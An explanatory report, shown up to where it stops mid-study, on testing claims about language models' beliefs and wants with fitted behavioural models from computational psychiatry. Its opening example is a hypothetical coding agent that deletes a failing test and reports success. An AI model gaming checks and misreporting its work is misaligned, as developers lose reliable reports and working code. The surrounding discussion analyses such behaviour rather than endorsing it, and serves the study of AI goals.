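# Testing claims about what language models believe and want with fitted models of behaviour

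## What it means to say that a language model believes or wants something

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers, journalists and users often explain what these programs do as they would explain a person's actions, by saying what the program believed and wanted. Philosophers disagree about whether such explanations can be literally true. Computational psychiatry, which studies mental illness by writing theories of belief and motivation as equations, suggests a way to test these explanations, because its researchers similarly have to infer the beliefs and wants of patients and laboratory animals from their behaviour.

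Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model connected to a code editor and a terminal, to repair a program until it passes all its tests. The agent deletes the one test that fails and reports success. A colleague explains that the agent wanted the tests to pass and believed nobody would look at the test file.

Saying that an agent deleted a test because it wanted a clean result and believed nobody would check could be a claim about its words, namely that it gives this reason when asked. It could also be a claim about its choices, that across many jobs the agent acts as if it aimed to pass tests and believed the test file was unwatched, and so stops deleting tests once the developer mentions a reviewer. Or it could be a claim about internal activity, that some pattern inside the network represents the absence of a reviewer and helps cause the deletion. Any of these can be true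 while the others are false. For example, an agent might write "nobody will check" but delete tests just as often when its instructions name a reviewer, in which case its choices don't support the belief it reports.

From here on, a *belief* is a state that represents how things are, changes with evidence and guides many different actions. A *want*, or desire, is a state that makes a system choose actions for their outcome, and change them when the outcome loses its value. A *goal* is the particular outcome that the system chooses its actions to bring about, here a full set of passing tests. If the agent keeps deleting tests after the developer has told it that the results no longer matter, it is following a routine rather than acting on a want for passing tests. Its statement that "nobody will check" doesn't express a belief if the agent makes it only when asked and nothing else the agent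 does depends on it.

Neither definition mentions feeling or consciousness, but people still argue over the word "belief". *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical post by Jessica on a statistics blog in January 2026, describes a speaker who uses "beliefs" in the decision theorist's sense, for a probability distribution that feeds into a choice. The audience objects to the word, then to "subjective", "representation" and "states", until time runs out. One reader compared the speaker's project with a 1987 paper by the economist John Rust, who tried to work out the rule Harold Zurcher used to decide when to replace bus engines by looking at what Zurcher did, without talking to him. This report uses "belief" and "want" in a sense close to Rust's, with the extra requirements about evidence and outcomes.

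### A few facts about language models

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs, so a single answer is weak evidence of a stable belief or want.

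Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how a language model produces its probabilities. The *weights* are numbers stored in the network. Developers set them by feeding existing text into the network and adjusting the weights so that it better predicts each next token. In further training, or fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate responses, and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The weights then stay fixed while people use the system. The *context* is the text the model is processing at a given moment, including its instructions and the conversation so far. The *activations* are the temporary activity this text produces in the network.

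The philosopher Grace Helton has argued, though not specifically about machines, that a mental state is not a belief if the person who has it cannot change it in response to evidence. Language models seem to have trouble meeting this condition because their weights are fixed. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the models do adapt to evidence in the context. After a few worked examples, they often answer the next question better, even though their weights have not changed. They lose what they learned this way when the conversation ends, unless someone puts it back into the text. So if a language model has beliefs that change, they may last no longer than a conversation.

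Training also provides a competing explanation for any response that we might explain by a model's beliefs and wants. People have often written sentences like "I wanted a clean result", so a network that predicts human text will write them too. The *extrapolation explanation* is that the response is only what the training text predicts for that input.

### Verbal theories and implemented models

The colleague's explanation of the deleted test is a verbal theory, and it fits too many possible outcomes. If the agent had left the test alone, the colleague could have said that the agent wanted the tests to pass but believed somebody would look. An *implemented model* is a theory written as equations or a program, so it produces behaviour that anyone can compare with data.

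Suppose a system repeatedly presses one of two buttons, which sometimes give rewards. The verbal theory is that it keeps pressing left because it believes left gives better rewards. A program can implement this theory by keeping an estimate of each button's expected reward and always pressing the button with the higher estimate. After each press, it moves that button's estimate halfway towards the reward it just gave. Suppose the estimates are 1.0 for left and 0.3 for right when left stops giving rewards. The left estimate falls to 0.5 after one unrewarded press and 0.25 after two, so the program switches to right on the third press. Nobody could have derived the timing of this switch from the verbal theory alone. A rival program that holds no expectations and simply repeats its last press never switches. Researchers usually choose numbers such as the size of the halfway step to match the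 behaviour as closely as possible, which produces a *fitted model* that they can compare with rivals.

Computational psychiatry applies this discipline to mental illness. Its aim, according to Adams, Huys and Roiser (*Computational Psychiatry*, 2015), is to describe in computational terms how the brain's biology, its environment and mental symptoms are related. Ferrante, Redish and colleagues (*Computational psychiatry*, 2018), reporting on a workshop at the US National Institute of Mental Health, saw its appeal in concrete theories that link brain circuits to behaviour and can be followed in either direction. Dayan and Montague (*Editorial*, 2017) wrote that the field was still at a very early stage when they launched a journal for it.

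Schulz and Dayan (2020), in *Computational Psychiatry for Computers*, proposed applying computational psychiatry to machines. They argue that many human failings come from the difficulty of the task and would affect anything that attempted it. Choosing perfectly in an uncertain and changing world takes more calculation than any system can finish, so every system must take shortcuts, and every shortcut fails somewhere. Following earlier work on patients, they sort failures into three kinds. First, a system may be solving the wrong problem, like an anxious person who arranges a whole life around avoiding one catastrophe, or a machine whose designer wrote down a bad objective. Second, it may have tendencies that suit a different environment. Their example is a 1980s apparatus in which a cup of food retreated at twice the speed of any chick that approached it and came nearer when the chick backed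 off. Chicks approach food by default, which was the wrong thing to do there. Third, a system may face the right problem but reach the wrong solution. For instance, it may repeat an action that used to be rewarded because it learned the action's value directly and never worked out what the action leads to.

Schulz and Dayan propose a programme of research, but they do not fit equations to any machine. They deliberately leave out emotions and warn that the foundations of computational psychiatry are themselves unsettled. In their leading examples, such as an imaginary machine that maximises the number of paperclips, somebody has given the machine an objective, and the question is what goes wrong. For language models, however, it is disputed whether the machine has any objective of its own.

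### Where philosophers disagree

Representationalists, in the tradition of Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a believer needs an internal state that represents what it believes and plays the right causal role in its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations because they meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation, including that a state carries information about the world and helps to produce behaviour. They do not conclude that language models have beliefs and wants, because the representations would also have to steer action consistently, and they consider the evidence for this inconclusive.

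Interpretationists, among them Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system wants whatever its actions tend to promote, and believes whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote it. They do not require any particular kind of internal state. On their view, beliefs and desires have content only in combination. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on software agents that run on language models, concludes that a tester therefore has to look at everything a system is disposed to do, and ask whether these dispositions together are what one would expect of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. One of its examples is an agent whose many separate acts all tend to promote a successful Valentine's Day party.

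Language itself may count as behaviour of this sort. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin by defending the idea that language models are like photocopiers, which pass on meanings that came from people. They find that this idea can account for most new text but is harder to defend when a language model refers to something new. Goldstein and Levinstein read them as holding that some outputs of this kind have meaning only if the language model is a genuine speaker.

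Coding agents strengthen the interpretationist's case, because they break a job into parts, write and test code over many steps and revise their plans when something fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein also list reasons for caution. The agent's goal comes from the user's instructions, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and the agent's tendencies come from several layers of training and prompting that need not form one set of wants. They give most weight to an objection they credit to Murray Shanahan and others, which is that slightly rewording a question can change a language model's behaviour a great deal, making it hard to see the system as taking many routes to one goal.

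They sketch two replies. The first is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so the agent playing chess in one conversation need not share the beliefs and wants of the agent writing poetry in another. The philosopher David Chalmers makes a similar proposal in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he argues that people talk to a quasi-agent tied to the memory of one conversation. Its quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires explain some of what beliefs and desires explain, whether or not they are the real thing. The second reply is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the unstable answers, and that the system sometimes writes what it does not believe. This reply is risky because if every inconsistency can count as a lie, no behaviour could show that the beliefs are missing. Anyone who defends it therefore needs to state beforehand a rule for when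 the lies should occur.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that literal meaning requires intentions of a certain kind, and that language models cannot plausibly have them. If so, the agent that writes "nobody will check" has not asserted anything. The argument is valid, but one of its premises concerns which intentions a language model can have, and that is close to what the tests are meant to find out.

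Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, reply to two common arguments that language models only appear to have minds. The first is that a system that really had some ability would not fail when the question changes slightly. They answer that a failure counts against an ability only if no other explanation is equally good. Language models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because the word can reach them in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry". They have no direct access to the letters, so the fault is more like bad eyesight than bad reasoning. People make systematic mistakes too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, without noticing that the ark was Noah's.

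The second argument against attributing beliefs to language models appeals to origins. It holds that a model only predicts the next token, so talk of beliefs adds nothing. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that the two explanations often do not compete, because finishing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be both a reasoning task and a prediction task. Nor is the next-token explanation clearly better, since it fits any output after the fact but does not help predict which output the model will produce. They would attribute beliefs and wants to language models in an undemanding sense, but hold back from attributing consciousness.

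They concede that training on human descriptions of experience plausibly explains in full why language models produce such descriptions. The concession seems to apply more widely than they allow, because a language model's statements about what it wants have the same kind of source and so are poor evidence of wants. The complaint about prediction applies only to loose versions of the doubt. The claim that a model matches surface patterns in its training text, and so will fail when the input is reworded, does make a prediction. Once someone specifies which text and which patterns, the extrapolation explanation can be tested against its rivals.

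Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, prefers to look for attitudes in the network itself. Much research on the insides of language models looks for concepts, but Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying a whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system might represent an earthquake as something that has happened or as something to bring about. Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging" as a long-term goal for researchers, meaning a running record of a system's most important beliefs, goals and probabilities. Active attitudes would appear in the activations and dormant ones in the weights. To avoid disputes about minds, Chalmers uses a broad sense of "attitude" in which even a thermostat represents that the room is at 60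 degrees and aims for 70.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Chalmers traces this programme to an older disagreement about what evidence an interpreter may use to work out what a stranger believes and wants. Davidson allowed only the stranger's behaviour, while David Lewis allowed every physical fact about the stranger, including those about the inside of the head. The difference matters because any amount of behaviour is consistent with conflicting accounts of what the stranger believes and wants.

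In a version of the two-button example, the left button always gives a blue chip and the right button always gives a red one. The system always presses left. The three readings below use numbers for how much the system wants what each button gives.

| Reading | Value of left | Value of right | Rule for choosing | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants what left gives and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Take the higher value | Left |
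| Wants what right gives and chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Take the lower value | Left |
| Wants nothing and repeats itself | 0 | 0 | Press left whatever the values | Left |

All three predict every press. The chicks with the retreating cup pose the same problem outside the toy example, because an observer who assumed they were choosing well would have to conclude that they wanted to stay hungry.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version. A system's policy, π, is the action it takes in each situation. Its reward function, R, gives a number for how much it wants each action in each situation. Its planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the system's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes them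 fit, such as the one that ignores R and outputs π. Observing more behaviour does not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly. An observer who guesses R and acts on the guess cannot rule out a loss at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

Scientists usually break such ties by preferring the simpler theory. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates a theory. Running the planner on the rewards produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy itself. The readings in the table need only the policy and a line or two of extra code, so they are close to this minimum and simplicity cannot rule them out. Nor can simplicity be used to distinguish a want from its opposite, because reversing a sensible reading takes only two minus signs. These results assume a programming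 language that can express such operations briefly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the sensible reading of a human is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. For example, it has to specify why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. If they are right, a preference for simpler readings favours the wrong ones.

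The argument was about human beings, but disputes about language models have the same structure. The claim that a model "only predicts the next token" is like the planner that ignores R, because it can reproduce any behaviour without involving a want. The claim that the model "believes otherwise and is lying" constrains the planner so little that any belief fits the behaviour.

People nevertheless infer what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. One that researchers often use is that the more a system values an option, the more often it picks it. This assumption handles random errors well, but an observer who relies on it will mistake a systematic error for a preference. People's normative assumptions developed among humans, and how well they fit a language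 model is an open question.

The theorem still applies to an implemented model, but the model makes the assumption explicit. The two-number program above assumes that the system presses the button with the higher expected pay, and a rival program can omit that line. Writing the rule down beforehand also lets interventions test it. If the chips are swapped so that blue is now on the right, a system that wants the blue chip and chooses well should move to the right, and one that repeats its earlier presses should stay on the left. (So should one that likes pressing left for its own sake, but that is not a want in the sense defined above, because it does not depend on what the press brings.) A system that wants the red chip and chooses badly will also move to the right, away from red. The swap can therefore distinguish repetition from wanting a chip, but it can't show which chip the system wants.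 Settling that requires a further assumption, for instance that a system with better information gets what it wants more often. A critic who says after the swap that the system wants nothing and merely has a routine of following blue chips may be right, but should have proposed that explanation beforehand.

The remaining help in telling what a system believes and wants comes from its internal workings. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a full house. Her opponent, Bob, can beat it only with four tens, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his manner that she will. These two explanations predict the same call but involve different programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is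 above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

Reading the program would settle the matter if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really stands for that. Nobody has labelled the variables in a brain or a neural network. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* raises this objection to attempts to infer attitudes from a network's internals alone. To find out what Alice's variable stands for, somebody has to deal her different cards, change how Bob plays, and watch both the variable and what she does next.

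## How a theory is fitted, compared and rejected

Dealing Alice new cards helps only if the two theories about her predict different moves with those cards. The same is true of experiments on patients, animals and machines, so Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, put the design of the task before the mathematics. They also want the difference to be visible in simple counts of the subject's choices, because in their experience fitting equations rarely reveals a process that leaves no trace in those counts.

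Their running example is a choice between two slot machines. One pays out on 20% of plays and the other on 80%, and a participant who doesn't know which is which makes 1,000 choices. It is useful to compare how often the participant stays with a machine after a payout and after a miss. Someone who learns from payouts stays more often after a payout, while someone who chooses at random stays equally often after either.

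### Writing the theories down

The usual theory of such choices is that people keep an estimate of what each option is worth and lean towards the better one. Its implemented model has two parts. One is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 as a theory of conditioning:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the estimated value of the option just chosen and r is the reward it gave, say 1 for a payout and 0 for a miss. The difference between them, r − V, is the prediction error. The *learning rate*, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far one outcome moves the estimate. The two-button program described earlier moved its estimate halfway towards each reward, so its learning rate was 0.5. At a learning rate of 1, the estimate is the last reward.

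The other part turns estimates into choices. For two options, A and B, the softmax rule is:

P(A) = exp(β·V(A)) / [exp(β·V(A)) + exp(β·V(B))]

The *inverse temperature*, β, says how strictly choices follow the estimates. At 0 every choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the option with the higher estimate wins almost every time. (This number belongs to the theory of the participant. It is separate from the temperature setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its next token.)

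In this value learner, V is the closest thing to a belief because it represents the reward from an option and changes with evidence. Wanting enters through the choice rule, which assumes that the participant chooses the option it values more. This is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

The most useful rival is a model that tends to repeat recent choices. Wilson and Collins write it with almost the same equation as value learning, but it tracks how often the participant has recently chosen each option and leaves out reward. Their candidates also include a model that chooses at random (some participants stop paying attention), a rule that stays after a win and shifts after a loss, and a mixture of value learning and repetition. They insist that the rivals should have a real chance of fitting best, and that researchers should put as much effort into fitting them as into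 fitting their favourite.

Other frameworks separate beliefs from wants differently. In *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry*, Schwartenbeck and Friston (2016) give the example of a maze in which a reward lies in the left or right arm and a cue at the bottom shows which. The participant can enter only one arm, so it helps to visit the cue first. In their framework, called active inference, an agent acts to bring about the outcomes it expects, so they write its preferences as expectations. They assign a reward +4 on a logarithmic scale and a neutral outcome 0, so the agent "expects" the reward about 55 times more strongly. A "prior belief" in a paper of this kind may therefore be what most people would call a want, and the equations alone don't determine which word is right.

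### Five choices

Suppose a participant chooses option A over option B five times in a row, and A is rewarded on trials 1 and 2 but not on trials 3 and 4. Under one theory, the participant learns the value of each option, with a learning rate of 0.5, an inverse temperature of 2 and both value estimates starting at 0. Under the other, the participant repeats the last choice with probability 0.8. On trial 1 there are no earlier choices or rewards to predict from, so both theories give A a probability of 0.5 and the comparison starts with trial 2.

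| Trial | Outcome of the choice before | Estimate for A | Value learner's probability of A | Repeater's probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Reward | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Reward | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 4 | No reward | 0.375 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 5 | No reward | 0.1875 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

Multiplying down each column gives the probability of the whole run of choices under each theory, called the theory's likelihood. It is about 0.24 for the value learner and 0.41 for the repeater. Almost all of the difference comes from the last two rows, the choices that followed a miss, where the product is 0.40 for the value learner and 0.64 for the repeater. For the two choices that followed a reward, the products are close, at 0.60 and 0.64.

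A reward leads the value learner to repeat its choice, which the repeater does anyway. If A had always been rewarded, the value learner's probability of choosing it would have settled at 0.88, and a repeater with its rate set to 0.88 would have matched that behaviour indefinitely. A system that keeps choosing an option that has always been rewarded therefore provides hardly any evidence that it does so *because* of the reward.

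### Setting the numbers

Fitting means searching for the values of the learning rate, the inverse temperature and the rate of repetition that make the observed choices most probable. Programs add the logarithms of the choices' probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, because the product of a thousand probabilities can be so small that a computer rounds it to zero.

In the five-trial example, fitting removes the repeater's lead. Raising the value learner's inverse temperature from 2 to 10 raises its likelihood from 0.24 to 0.84. Raising the repeater's rate also increases its likelihood, and both likelihoods can get arbitrarily close to 1. The value learner can match the repeater because its estimate for B stays at 0, since the participant never tries B, while its estimate for A shrinks after a miss but stays above 0. A value learner that follows its estimates strictly enough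 will therefore keep choosing A after any number of misses.

Suppose that both estimates start at 0.5, as if the participant expected each option to give a reward half the time. After two rewards and two misses, A's estimate is no higher than 0.5 whatever the learning rate, so the value learner can give A at most an even chance on trial 5. The repeater can still give A a probability arbitrarily close to 1. The same five choices now favour the repeater over the fitted value learner by at least about two to one, because of a starting value that few readers of a paper would check. A better experiment would avoid relying on that assumption by letting the participant find out beforehand that B sometimes gives a reward.

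Finding the best-fitting numbers is also hard. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, prove that the fitting problem for a wide range of value learners is not convex. A program that keeps improving the fit step by step is therefore not guaranteed to reach the best one, and in the worst case the time needed to be certain grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They offer a relaxed version of the problem that a computer can solve reliably. The common but cruder remedy is to run the search from many random starting points and keep the best result.

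### Penalties for flexibility

A theory with more adjustable numbers can nearly always fit the same data better. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a theory with one number per trial, which records what the participant chose. It fits perfectly but predicts nothing about the next experiment. A fair comparison therefore has to penalise theories for extra adjustable numbers.

The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, charges by the number:

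BIC = −2 ln L + k ln T

Here L is the likelihood at the best-fitting numbers, k is how many numbers the researcher fitted and T is how many choices there were. The theory with the lowest score is preferred. An extra number lowers the score only if it multiplies the likelihood by more than the square root of T, which is about 32 for 1,000 choices. Under a popular alternative, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), the factor is only about 2.7 per extra number, whatever the value of T. The two criteria can therefore lead to different theories being chosen from the same data.

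Bayesian researchers often prefer to compare *model evidence*, which Schwartenbeck and Friston define as the likelihood averaged over all the values a theory's numbers could have had, weighted by how plausible each value was beforehand. Averaging automatically penalises vague theories. A repeater whose rate is exactly 0.8 gives the last four choices a probability of 0.41. If its rate could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, the average drops to 0.20, because most of those rates predict the choices badly. For realistic theories nobody can calculate the average exactly, and BIC is one rough approximation to it.

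Leave-one-out scores test a theory on data it wasn't fitted to, instead of applying a penalty. The researcher hides one observation, fits the theory to all the others, and records the probability it gives to the hidden one. After doing this for every observation, the researcher adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. A theory that has merely fitted noise will predict the hidden observations badly. In learning experiments, each choice depends on the ones before it, so it can make more sense to hide all of one person's choices at once.

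People also differ, so adding up everybody's scores can mislead. In a group of ten, each of nine participants might make choices that are, taken together, three times more probable under the repeater, while the tenth participant's are a million times more probable under the value learner. Multiplying the ten ratios then favours the value learner by about fifty to one because of one participant. Group-level Bayesian model selection allows different people to follow different theories and estimates how common each theory is in the population. The brain-imaging study *Lateral and Medial Ventral Occipitotemporal Regions Interact During the Recognition of Images* (2016) used it for this reason.

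Papers usually report the result as an exceedance probability, the probability that one theory is more common than any of its rivals. A "protected" version accounts for the chance that the apparent differences are due to luck. Neither figure is the share of people the theory describes. In a large enough sample, a theory that fits six people in ten can have an exceedance probability of 0.99.

Researchers have not settled how many participants such a comparison needs. Piray argued in 2025 that many published comparisons may have had too little data to pick the right theory. Two replies, *Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in Piray's power analysis for computational model selection* and *Effect size assumptions in power analyses of computational modelling studies*, examine the assumptions behind Piray's power analysis, and the second reports little consensus on how to do such analyses.

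### Recovery checks

Before trusting a fitted parameter, a researcher can check the fitting procedure with *parameter recovery*, which means simulating participants with chosen parameter values, fitting the model to their choices, and seeing whether the fit returns those values. Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times for a value learner playing their two slot machines. Recovery was fairly good when the inverse temperature was between about 1 and 10, and worse outside that range. Participants with inverse temperatures of 20 and 40, for example, both pick the better machine nearly every time, so their choices are hard to tell apart.

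Leaving a habit out of a model can also distort the estimates of the parameters it does include. In another of their simulations, the participants favoured one side regardless of value. A value-learning model fitted without a term for this bias gave poor estimates of both the learning rate and the inverse temperature. Adding the term made both estimates much better.

Published results vary. The 2025 study *How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports a correlation of 0.95 between true and recovered learning rates. *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* (2026) reports correlations of 0.75 for one theory and above 0.9 for its rival. Even a perfect correlation is a best case, because the simulated participants follow the equations and real ones probably don't. A well-recovered estimate may still change when the person repeats the task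 a few weeks later.

*Model recovery* applies the same idea to comparing theories. The researcher simulates data from each candidate, fits all the candidates to each simulated dataset, and counts how often the theory that generated the data is selected. In the anxiety study, the correct theory was selected in 104 of 120 simulations from one candidate and 101 of 120 from the other.

Wilson and Collins ran this check on their five candidates with fairly noisy choices. The random presser won every dataset it had generated, but it also won many that other candidates had generated. When it won, there was only a 54% chance that it had generated the data. The mixture of value learning and repetition, the most complex of the five, won only 30% of the datasets it had generated, but when it won, there was a 97% chance that it had generated the data.

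Kolossa and Kopp (2016), in *Mind the Noise When Identifying Computational Models of Cognition from Brain Activity*, found something similar with simulated brain recordings. When there were very few data points, the simplest model generally beat the one that had produced the data. So if a model of random pressing wins the comparison in a short, noisy experiment, the system may still have a belief or want that the experiment failed to detect.

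### Why the winner can still be wrong

Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin argued in *The importance of falsification in computational cognitive modeling* (2017) that winning a comparison is not enough, because one model will always win, even if all of them are bad. Wilson and Collins retell their main example, which uses a simulated value learner in a reversal task, where the good option becomes the bad one partway through and the learner has to switch. Two models were fitted to the learner's choices. One repeats earlier choices and ignores reward, while the other repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss. The first model fits better on every numerical measure.

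Yet the repeater cannot be right, because it doesn't respond to reward and so has no reason to reverse. It wins because the fitting program gives each candidate the participant's actual history at every trial and scores only its prediction of the next choice. A value learner makes long runs of the same choice. If it picks A twenty times and then B twenty times, "same again" is correct for 38 of the 39 choices after the first. Once the participant has switched, the history given to the repeater ends in B, so it predicts B, as if it had followed the reversal.

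The *simulation check* removes this help. The researcher sets the best-fitting theory's parameters to their fitted values, runs it through the task from the beginning using its own choices, and analyses the simulated behaviour as if it had come from participants. In the reversal task, the repeater carries on as before when the good option turns bad, so the researcher has to reject it despite its better fit. The remaining candidate fitted worse than this plainly false theory, which strongly suggests that a better theory exists. It is also wrong, because the data came from a value learner that was not among the candidates.

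A fitted model can also fail a simulation check by doing better at the task than the agent it was fitted to. Wilson and Collins simulated an agent that learned which of three actions tended to be rewarded but ignored the pictures that showed which one was correct. They then fitted its choices with a model that did use the pictures. The model gave these choices a higher likelihood than it gave to choices from a simulated agent that used the pictures, because the first agent was less noisy and so easier to predict. When they simulated the model with its fitted parameters, it did far better at the task than the first agent had. Likelihood alone would have wrongly suggested that this agent had learned from the pictures. Some fitted models of language models' choices also fail a simulation check.

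*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) provides the strongest published case. It reanalysed seven datasets covering 594 people. In the main task, participants learn by trial and error which of three keys goes with each picture, with two to six pictures to learn at a time. The accepted theory combined a fast but limited short-term memory with slow value learning. It reproduced people's learning curves, which climb quickly with two pictures and slowly with six.

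Collins looked at the mistakes instead. With three keys, every picture has two wrong answers, so the mistakes can show whether people avoid the wrong key they have pressed more often for that picture. A value learner should avoid it, because each failure lowers that key's value. People did so when they had few pictures to learn, but with six pictures the avoidance disappeared in four of the five datasets that included that many. In two datasets, when people had many pictures to learn, their late mistakes tended to repeat the error they had made more often.

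Every combination of memory and value learning that Collins simulated kept avoiding old errors when there were six pictures. One version ignored failures in its value-learning part but still avoided them too much, because its memory part used them. Collins reproduced the mistakes by combining memory with a slow process that strengthens the link between a picture and whichever key the person pressed, right or wrong. This habit-like process would never learn the task alone. But memory leads the person to press good keys often enough for repetition to entrench them, so the combination resembles value learning. In a simulated two-option task, the slow process even developed much the same preferences as a real value learner.

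The people in this study behaved like the repeater in the five-trial example. Experiments with only two options are very common, and some of the behaviour that researchers have attributed to learned values in them may be repetition combined with some use of memory. Collins does not claim to have ruled out value learning altogether. A model with all three processes fitted worse than the best-fitting model but could reproduce the errors, so another task might still show evidence of value learning.

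The study also shows why recovery checks have to come before deciding between theories. Collins's simulations showed that selecting by BIC favoured theories that were too simple, so the comparison used AIC.

The evidence is more mixed in a study of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Leone, Postel and colleagues (2022), in *Altered predictive control during memory suppression in PTSD*, tested 101 people who had lived through the November 2015 attacks in Paris, 55 of them with full or partial PTSD, and 72 people who had not been there. Participants first learned to associate words with pictures of objects. They then saw some of the words again while trying to keep the object out of mind, and reported after each word whether the object had come to mind anyway (an intrusion). The belief studied was their expectation that the next word would bring an intrusion.

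The researchers implemented nine models of that belief, crossing three learning rules with three sources of evidence: the run of recent trials, the history of the particular word, or both. The rules were Rescorla-Wagner, the Kalman filter and the hierarchical Gaussian filter. The last two adjust their learning rate according to how uncertain the current estimate is. The researchers simulated each model 20,000 times and checked whether it produced the falling rate of intrusions that participants had reported over four sessions.

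Four of the nine models missed the real rate by 14 to 29 percentage points. These were the Rescorla-Wagner and Kalman versions that used the run of recent trials, alone or with the word's history. The versions of these two rules that used only the word's history came within 2 points and tracked the decline more closely than any version of the eventual winner. But they did poorly on recovery, because the correlations between their true and recovered parameter values were practically zero and their simulated data could not reliably show which source of evidence had generated it.

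That left the hierarchical filter, and the group-level comparison favoured the version that used both sources, but the support for it is weak. When the researchers refitted the model to simulated data, the true and recovered values of the number that sets how fast its beliefs change had a correlation of 0.26 in one version and 0.40 in another. *Statistical learning shapes pain perception and prediction independently of external cues* (2024) rates anything under 0.5 as poor. For 10 of the participants, whose intrusions occurred more or less at random, the fit just returned the value the researchers had assumed at the start. The researchers had also tuned an extra number in each simulation to bring it close to the real intrusion rates, which made the check easier to pass, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

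Leone and colleagues report that people with PTSD revised their expectations about particular words more slowly than people who had not been exposed to the attacks (p = 0.037, though the resampling interval just includes zero). This is weak support for a difference in belief, because the estimate of this speed recovers poorly. The study's main results, on how the brain suppresses memories, rest on the trial-by-trial expectations, which recovered much better.

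### Theories that nobody wrote down

All these checks are limited to the theories that the researchers considered. A comparison finds the best of those, but there are infinitely many others, a problem that Wilson and Collins call the elephant in the room. There is also no agreed point at which a simulation is close enough to count as a pass. Wilson and Collins advise using the places where the simulation goes wrong to build a better theory, then testing that theory on new data from a situation it was not built for.

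Some researchers now use machines to help draw up the list of candidate theories. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) put neural networks inside an otherwise readable theory, so that each part could take almost any form that fitted the data. They could then test which of the usual assumptions about learning were needed to explain the data. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) describes an AI search for whole programs that predict behaviour. In one of the datasets, people chose repeatedly among four keys for between 1 and 100 points.

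When the researchers automatically removed parts of the discovered program, they found that it could just as well replace the chosen key's old value with the latest reward. It had first appeared to adjust that value slightly after each reward, as in Rescorla and Wagner's model. Only the values of the keys the person had *not* chosen changed gradually, moving towards the average of recent rewards. The program therefore makes the odd prediction that a good reward on the last trial should make people stay with a key, but good rewards on earlier trials should make them more likely to leave it. Those earlier rewards have raised the value of the other keys and no longer affect the value of this one.

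## Patient and animal studies of belief: hallucinations, delusions and helplessness

Psychiatrists often explain a symptom by something the patient believes. They have proposed that people hear voices because they expect them too strongly, form delusions because they make up their minds on too little evidence, and give up because they have learned that nothing they do makes a difference. Researchers have tested all three ideas, and each time a rival explanation predicted much of the same behaviour.

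### Tones that nobody played

If a picture and a sound occur together often enough, some people will report the sound when they see only the picture. Psychologists have known about these *conditioned hallucinations* for decades, though results vary widely between studies. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (Fry, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) reviews one early study that found no effect and a later one in which up to 95% of participants had at least one such hallucination.

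Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning–induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, used hallucinations induced by conditioning to test a theory about hearing voices. According to the theory, perception combines sensory evidence with a *prior*, which is what the person already expects, and people who hallucinate give the prior too much weight. They recruited 15 people with a psychotic illness who heard voices, 14 with a similar illness who did not, 15 who heard voices every day but had no diagnosis, and 15 with neither voices nor a diagnosis. Including healthy people who heard voices let them separate the effects of hearing voices from the effects of illness.

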